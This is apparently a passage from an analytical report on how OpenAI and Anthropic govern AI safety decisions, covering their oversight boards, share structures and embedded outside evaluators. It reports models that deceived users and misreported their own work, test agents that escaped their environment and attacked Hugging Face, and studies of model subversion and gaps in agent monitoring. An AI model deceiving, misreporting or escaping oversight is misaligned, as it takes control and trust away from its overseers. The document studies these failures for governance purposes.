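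OpenAI has also not published how it defines "safety and security" for this purpose. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee deals with the whole range of safety issues in widely used AI systems, including harm to users' mental health.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

Before Christiano joined, the foundation had ten directors, and every one except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, who joined in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Under the memorandum, the company's board decides whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence.

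The overlap has an advantage, because directors who sit on both boards know the business first-hand. But when the foundation assesses the company's board, nearly all its directors are assessing themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's charitable work creates a subtler pressure, because even a director who has no shares and cares only about good causes could hesitate to delay a model. If the foundation's stake is worth $190 billion and the delay would reduce the company's value by 1%, the foundation loses $1.9 billion that it could have spent on medical research.

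Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He joined the foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is the committee's second member who owes no duty to the company's investors, and he can question the company's researchers as a specialist. If the committee's other members are unchanged, three of the five still sit on both boards.

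In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Someone who says this publicly while joining the board is unlikely to be there to protect the share price. Still, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and he did not ask anyone to rely on his character.

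### Whether the committee has used its power

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee's requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee has real influence, and even Not For Private Gain counts OpenAI as compliant on this point. His mention of a final review suggests that in practice the company waits for the committee. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

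OpenAI has held back models since then, though it is unclear whether the committee was involved. In August 2026 the company slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards.

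Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework did not yet specify safeguards for a model at this level, so the company had to work them out as it went. In such a case, the committee's power to go beyond the company's written limits could matter a great deal.

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell people what it had or had not done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and keeping it from giving up too easily.

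Executives who care about safety would have withheld this model, but executives who cared only about the business might have done the same. OpenAI had just admitted that its AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems in a series of incidents, and customers have little use for a model that misreports its own work. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release, but not what it would do if a dangerous model were also very profitable.

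### What the committee would need in a serious dispute

One of those incidents happened during internal testing, which a power over releases does not cover. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it, and the company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack. Outside researchers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

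The committee had no release to halt, but its general authority covers how OpenAI develops models, and it could have demanded a pause in testing if it had known about the warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. If the company did not understand what its models were doing, even complete honesty towards the committee would not have been enough, and the committee would have needed its own people to examine the evidence.

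The committee is better placed than the 2023 board to keep the support of staff. Employees who would revolt over the dismissal of a popular chief executive may put up with a delay of a few weeks, especially if the company's safety researchers agree with it. That may be why Kolter met no pushback. Cancelling a model on which the company's future seemed to depend would be much harder. OpenAI's valuation is now about ten times what it was in the 2024 share sale, so employees and investors have far more to lose, and they could still threaten to leave.

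Money is the easiest of these problems to solve. In March 2026 the foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. If it spent 2% of that on oversight, it would have $20 million, enough for 40 people at $500,000 each. The committee's five members work part-time, and if each gave it one day a week, their combined hours would equal those of one full-time employee. The foundation has hired people to make grants but, as far as the public knows, nobody to support the committee. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, where that division of labour is reasonable, but an overseer that leaves all the expertise with the company will find it hard to disagree with it.

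The foundation could also ask the company for staff. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide. Nine of that board's eleven members, including Altman, are also directors of the company.

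## Anthropic's trust and founder share

At OpenAI, most of the people who protect the mission also sit on the board of the business. At Anthropic, that role belongs to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors but are not directors themselves. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters, leaving outside investors with a claim on the profits but very little power.

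### Who holds which votes

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. The offering and a private sale to seven technology companies together came to nearly $120 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic set out five classes of stock in its October prospectus, and the final prospectus kept the same division of power between the trust and the founders.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
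| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |

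The general vote elects the other three directors, and the founders' single Class F share is enough to win it. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast that share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, the founders' votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide the outcome (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

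The founders needed a special share because they own too little of the company to control it otherwise. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

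Jensen and Meckling's theory gives investors reason to worry about this gap. After the gifts, a decision that cost shareholders $100 billion would cost the founders only about $2 billion between them, so they would bear little of the loss from indulging themselves. But the gap could also help the public, because the founders would lose less money by holding back a profitable but dangerous model. Money would still matter to them, since each founder's remaining shares would be worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

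Founder control is common among technology companies, and it has not obviously hurt their investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of promising companies can probably insist on more votes, so the votes may not have caused the better returns. The figures also don't measure how founders treat people outside the company.

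### Stewards at the top, agents on the board

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because being a public benefit corporation doesn't make directors accountable to the public or give them an incentive to protect it. The trustees' power to remove directors is meant to provide both. This part of the design follows agency theory, since it assumes that directors may come to side with shareholders and will be more careful if they can lose their seats.

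The design places much more trust in the trustees. Anthropic reports that they hold no shares in the company and take none of its profits, which removes one motive for neglecting the mission. Otherwise the design relies on their character. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. An inattentive trustee answers to the other trustees, but not to investors or a public agency.

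The founders' share relies even more clearly on stewardship, because Anthropic justifies their votes by their commitment to its mission. The employees' vote is a check of the kind agency theorists recommend, because it lets people who know the company well resist a choice by those above them. The value of this check depends on what employees want, which neither theory can predict.

### A dispute over one seat

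If the trustees come to think that the board is too ready to approve dangerous releases, they cannot stop a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company and change the board.

The founders and the trust can each fill three of the seven seats with their own votes. The trust needs a fourth seat for a majority, but Zinner reports that it needs additional approval to fill that seat.

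If the trustees chose an AI safety researcher for this seat, the nominating committee could object, and the choice would then go to the employees. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. She would help decide whether to oppose someone who would supervise her and her brother. KSL explains that Nasdaq permits this because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. So the trust's existence, which should protect the board's independence, has allowed an executive to join the committee that vets directors.

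If employees sided with the trustees, the researcher would join the board and the trust would have four directors of its choosing. If they sided with the committee, the trustees would have to find a more acceptable candidate, and in the meantime their three directors would face the founders' three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive broke ties under the charter that applied before the offering. If that rule still applies, an empty seat gives Dario Amodei the deciding vote in the kind of dispute for which Anthropic created the trust. This is a realistic possibility, since one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and the trustees had not replaced him by early October.

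Removing a director from this seat could lead to the same fight. The trustees might have chosen someone who later began siding with the executives on every release. They could replace their other three directors, but if the committee objected to removing the fourth and employees voted to keep that director, the trustees would still be one vote short.

Employees might well support the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff supported Sam Altman in 2023. But it is easier to follow one's conscience by voting than by threatening to resign. If delaying a model would cost an employee $100,000, and their vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the matter, voting for the delay costs them $100 on average. Unlike the shareholders in Hart and Zingales's takeover example, employees gain nothing by abandoning their principles, as long as managers cannot find out how each person voted.

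### When the founders leave, and how the trust could end

Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining in their joint company. Until then, the share keeps all its votes even as founders leave. When only three are left, any two who agree could control 50.1% of the general vote.

After the share disappears, ordinary shareholders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. KSL reports that the board will also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, which is an old defence against hostile takeovers. The seven directors would divide into groups of two, two and three, so a buyer who won every contest would still need two rounds of elections to gain a majority. No buyer can win a majority through elections while the trust keeps its four seats, so this defence matters mainly if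 the trust loses its power too. In that case, the company's charter would still require directors to follow its public benefit provisions, though the people affected could not sue to enforce them.

It is harder to establish how the trust could lose its power. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the arrangement was an experiment that a large enough majority of shareholders could change without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, and so had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. According to Governance Intelligence, Fried and Reiter saw such an override as protection for investors that might also weaken directors who wanted to put safety first.

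loops looked for the override in the charter that applied before the offering and did not find one. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. In early October 2026 the voting agreement was private too, although it may restrict whom the trust can elect, and so was an agreement on investors' rights. These documents matter more than most company paperwork, because one sentence in them could decide whether the trustees can outlast a conflict with the founders.

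The public offering changed who could overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees do so together. If that is right, the trust is now well protected against investors, who cannot outvote the founders, but less well protected against the founders, who would need only the employees' agreement. Stokel-Walker describes changing the structure as very difficult because several parties must agree, but the founders and employees may often agree.

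### Independence, expertise and an untested power

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the mission but also raised doubts about the trustees' independence. Both could be true, because founders who want the mission to outlast them will look for people who believe in it, and such people will probably think well of the founders. As on a friendly board, the founders and trustees may then find it hard to notice a mistake they share.

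Critics also question whether the trustees know enough about AI. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, was among the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government. He is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

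The directors have a similar range of experience. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan has relevant experience. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. He has had to decide many times whether the evidence for a product's safety was good enough, often when a delay would be expensive. But regulators specify much of that evidence for drugs, while an AI company largely designs its own tests.

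It is also unclear how the trustees' power would affect the release of a particular model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for Anthropic's executives to leave such decisions to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would first have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule the executives. The trust receives advance notice of some decisions, including, according to loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. For an ordinary release, customers might already be using the model by the time the trustees had changed the board.

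The trustees have never publicly removed a director against the founders' wishes. This may mean that the threat of removal is enough, that no serious disagreement has arisen, or that the trustees would not dare. An outsider could learn more from one rejected proposal, or from minutes showing that a trust-elected director changed a release, than from years without visible conflict.

### Partners without votes

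Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before a small adjustment for extra shares in the offering, and neither can vote on general matters. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have other rights through contracts governing when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Nothing shows that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned that weakening shareholders might leave AI companies exposed to more important pressures, and Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

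About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year from 30 September 2026, or close to $6 billion a month. If the company stopped selling its models for three months, it would still owe about $18 billion over that time. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, so it could afford such a pause for now. In later years, it will need revenue to grow fast enough to pay for capacity it has already ordered, so directors will find it harder to stop a model that should bring in that revenue.

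### A safety promise under competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers some evidence of how the company's commitments hold up under such pressure. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. But the board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and nobody would forfeit anything if it did, so the promise had little of what Jensen and Meckling call bonding.

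Anthropic weakened parts of the policy over the next two years. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each higher level before developing models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third level, which no longer required protection against theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that level to. The company may have learned only late what security it could achieve, but the timing is also consistent with its having adjusted the standard to suit the launch.

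In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its central promise to stop developing models even if its competitors did not. It would instead publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and would consider delaying development if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the danger of catastrophe was significant. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would help nobody. The company added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet the highest security requirements alone.

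The argument about competitors is reasonable in principle. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's work creates a 1% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' work creates an 8% risk. Stopping would remove the 1%, but less careful rivals would take over Anthropic's customers and researchers. Stopping would make the world more dangerous if that raised the rivals' risk by more than one percentage point, and safer if it raised it by less. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people who estimated them at Anthropic had billions of dollars and years of work at stake.

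Anthropic already had powerful competitors when it made the promise, which counts against it. Either it badly underestimated how strong the competition would become, or it made a promise it would keep only while that was easy. The commitments that survived, to publish plans and risk assessments, are far less demanding than stopping. Anthropic has since agreed to admit outside evaluators, which is a more demanding commitment. The trustees' role in the revision is unknown. They may have agreed with the reasons, but they did not publicly object when the company withdrew its most important safety promise.

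### Comparing structure with conduct

Lévesque (2026), a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, asks whether structures like Anthropic's affect what AI companies do. *Public Good or Private Gain?* compares three companies that all claim to be building AI for humanity's benefit but have different legal forms. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have special arrangements to protect their missions. Lévesque describes these structures, compares them with the companies' practices, and considers ways to enforce their missions.

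Comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind makes sense because their stated missions are similar but their structures differ. Google DeepMind is the baseline because it has no special protection for its mission. If OpenAI and Anthropic behave much like it, their protections probably don't achieve much. OpenAI has also changed its structure, which allows some comparison of the company before and after.

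In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report, Lévesque concludes that structure alone does not make AI companies live up to their missions. The evidence supports this well. OpenAI's first board had complete legal power over the business but could not uphold its most important decision. Anthropic had a trust and a legal duty to weigh the public benefit when it withdrew its promise to stop. These failures are enough to show that a structure can fail, but not how often it will.

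The report goes further and claims that all three companies resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. Evidence from three companies cannot establish this. They compete for the same customers and researchers, so their similar behaviour could come from strong competition rather than weak governance structures. OpenAI also changed its structure partly because it needed money, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without its trust, and it might have released some models sooner or weakened its safety policy further.

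There are also counterexamples. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally requested two delays. In February 2026, the same month in which it weakened its safety policy, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The refusal may have won Anthropic some goodwill among customers and staff, but a company that always puts money first would be unlikely to make it.

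That refusal is better evidence for the founders' stewardship than for the trust. Dario Amodei announced it himself, and nothing suggests that the trustees had to insist. Showing that the structure binds the company would require a case in which the founders wanted to go ahead and the directors elected by the trust stopped them.

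## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trustees learn most of what they know about a model from the company that built it. Embedded evaluators could give them another source. These are outside assessors with roughly an employee's access to an AI company's systems, staff and documents. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit them, and both companies have since done so on rather different terms.

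AI companies had used outside testers for years, but the testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before release and sent it questions through an interface. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, objects to this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs, and testers who have only the model cannot check those.

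### The promises of September 2026

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of them. He cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

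Two of the terms were especially demanding. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Nolan also reports that Anthropic was under pressure that week. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and several current employees publicly agreed. Because Anthropic made the promise under this pressure, how it keeps the promise will be better evidence of its motives than the promise itself.

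Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to much less.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies to admit several evaluation organisations, give them the same access as highly privileged employees and let them speak directly to the board. They also wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and to keep their funding after an unflattering report.

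### What the companies have set up

In October, Anthropic let a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six evaluators equipment and a place to work. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that it is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

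In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Arrangement | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert OpenAI's safeguards |
| Transluce | A team on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and the monitoring of its models |
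| Goodfire | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Finding and fixing problems during training |

This is much narrower than an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

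Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for choosing credible partners without being forced to, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right, at least for now. Even so, the evaluators will see training data, source code and unreleased models, which most earlier testers did not see. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

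### Seven choices for a host and its evaluators

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do evaluators examine? | The monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the limits on what those agents can do, or the models' own behaviour | All three at a minimum, and later other areas such as security |
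| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the company chooses, at intervals, after particular events or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
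| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government if they fail to act |

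Under the recommendation on access, the company would give evaluators whatever they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. Under OpenAI's list of approved staff, evaluators instead have to ask for an exception and justify it.

Charnock and colleagues would let the company redact sensitive information before publication, but not embarrassing findings. Evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a plan for acting on the recommendations.

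They also mention reassuring nervous executives with clauses that would let a company withdraw before evaluators publish anything. Such a clause could undo much of the benefit. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments and find serious problems in three. If the companies withdraw from those three, the public sees seven favourable reports and may conclude that the industry is in good order. Evaluators could prevent this by announcing each assessment when it starts and reporting if the company ends it early, since an unexplained withdrawal would then be a warning.

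The order in which people hear about a serious concern also matters. Embedded evaluators cannot stop a release, so their findings have to reach someone who can. If a senior employee decides which concerns are serious enough for the board, that person could filter out the ones it most needs to hear. Prompt and direct contact with the board, which the AI Evaluator Forum demands, would avoid this. Evaluators could then tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trustees what executives had not told them.

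### Testing what a company says about itself

Apollo Research prefers to start from claims that a company has to be able to make. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the results. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it lists four claims about subversion, by which it means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors:

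- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests did not find a tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
- The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A single counterexample would disprove the claim that no model ever attempted subversion, but evaluators would need a lot of evidence to support it. Suppose they review 3,000 randomly chosen records of AI agents at work and find no attempts. They can then be about 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than one record in 1,000. If the company has a million records, almost 1,000 of them could still contain attempts. The calculation also assumes that evaluators would recognise any attempt they saw, so confidence that no model attempted subversion depends on the claim about detection.

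Evaluators who work this way do not have to decide whether executives are stewards or agents, because the same tests would expose both lies and sincere mistakes. A company could also try to offer only claims it knows will pass, much as some nursing homes set easy goals in their care plans, but Apollo's fixed list makes this harder.

Its weakness is that evaluators may miss dangers that nobody has made a claim about. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have a broader role partly so that they can find them. The two proposals would work well together if evaluators tested the agreed claims and kept some of their time for investigating whatever looked odd. Six evaluators who each spent a fifth of their time this way would equal 1.2 full-time investigators.

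Apollo is testing the four claims in its pilot at OpenAI. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo considers it essential that the agreement gives it the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### What evaluators have found so far

The early assessments are the best evidence that inside access is useful. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found weaknesses the company had not known about.

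In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a similar test at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. One works for METR and the other for Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They could read OpenAI's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found gaps in what the company monitored and gave its staff a 61-page report. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, but some changes were already in progress during the test, so the evaluators may not have caused all the improvement.

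Access does not help much without enough time and people. In a separate investigation, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not query the model involved and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

METR's first reports on Anthropic since September are a better test of the right to publish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR therefore publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, although its overall conclusion was reassuring.

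Readers could check much less of a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, and withholding such information would also be in the public's interest. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know roughly how much they are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

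### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluator

Both companies choose their outside evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Economists have good experimental evidence on how this kind of control affects auditors, though it comes from factories in India.

In the state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of these auditors' measurements to check their figures. In the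 second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

The old system produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

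Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully under the new rules and continued as before under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. As in the laboratory games where a neutral party imposed the minimum, people's behaviour depended heavily on the conditions they were placed in.

A simple model helps to explain this. Let F be the value of an auditor's future work for a client and q the extra chance of losing it after an unwelcome report. Let d be the chance that a re-check exposes a false report and P what exposure would cost the auditor. An auditor who cares only about money will tell the truth if

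q × F < d × P

Suppose an auditor's future work is worth $2 million and an unwelcome report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. An honest report then costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If a re-check has a 20% chance of exposing a lie and exposure costs $1 million, lying costs only $200,000 on average, so the auditor lies. Random assignment removes the added risk of losing future work, so even a modest chance of a re-check is enough to make honesty the better choice. Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes together, so their experiment cannot establish how much each one contributed.

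The result is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them. Applying it to AI companies is an inference, and parts of it apply poorly. A technician can remeasure smoke from a chimney and compare the figure with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat had many auditors, while few organisations can assess a frontier model. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas embedded evaluators mostly report to the company and the public.

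Evaluators whom AI companies do not pay can also have something to lose. As of 2025, METR relied on donations and took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits. Such a group mostly stands to lose that access. An evaluator who sincerely wants to make AI safer may soften one report to keep its access and prevent something worse later. A steward of the evaluation organisation might reason this way even if the organisation takes no money from the company.

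Accenture raises a more familiar concern about conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In December 2025, the two companies had already formed a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. This partnership seems hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, which rule out evaluators with other significant commercial business at the company they assess. Accenture's evaluators may be scrupulous, but a damaging report on Claude could hurt their employer's sales.

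A version of the Gujarat system would still be possible with only a few evaluators. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators from an approved list and have a second organisation repeat part of each assessment. Until such a system exists, OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trustees could hire the evaluators themselves. Executives could then no longer dismiss the evaluators, but the company would still control their access to its buildings and computers.

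### Whether staff will speak freely

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, which might make the monitoring easier for staff to accept. In laboratory experiments, workers objected less to control that they had reason to see as legitimate, and airline captains accepted monitoring after their union had reviewed it. But neither group had outsiders in their workplace who might publish what they learned. Executives issued the invitations at the AI companies, so engineers may not feel that they invited the evaluators themselves.

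Employees may nevertheless tell an evaluator things they would not tell a manager. Charnock and colleagues expect that informal conversations could bring out concerns that staff have never raised with management. They mention this as a risk to company secrets, but it is also one of the main reasons for an overseer to have people on site. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

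OpenAI's terms make conversations with its employees less useful. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because a single employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, but it also gives OpenAI some say over whether employees' criticism is published. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

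The list of approved staff may do more harm. If OpenAI has approved ten people to talk to a team and a worrying fact appears in the team's report, managers have only ten people to suspect. An employee who isn't on the list has to accept that the company will know about the conversation before it properly begins, so either employee needs much more courage than a pilot using NASA's confidential reporting system.

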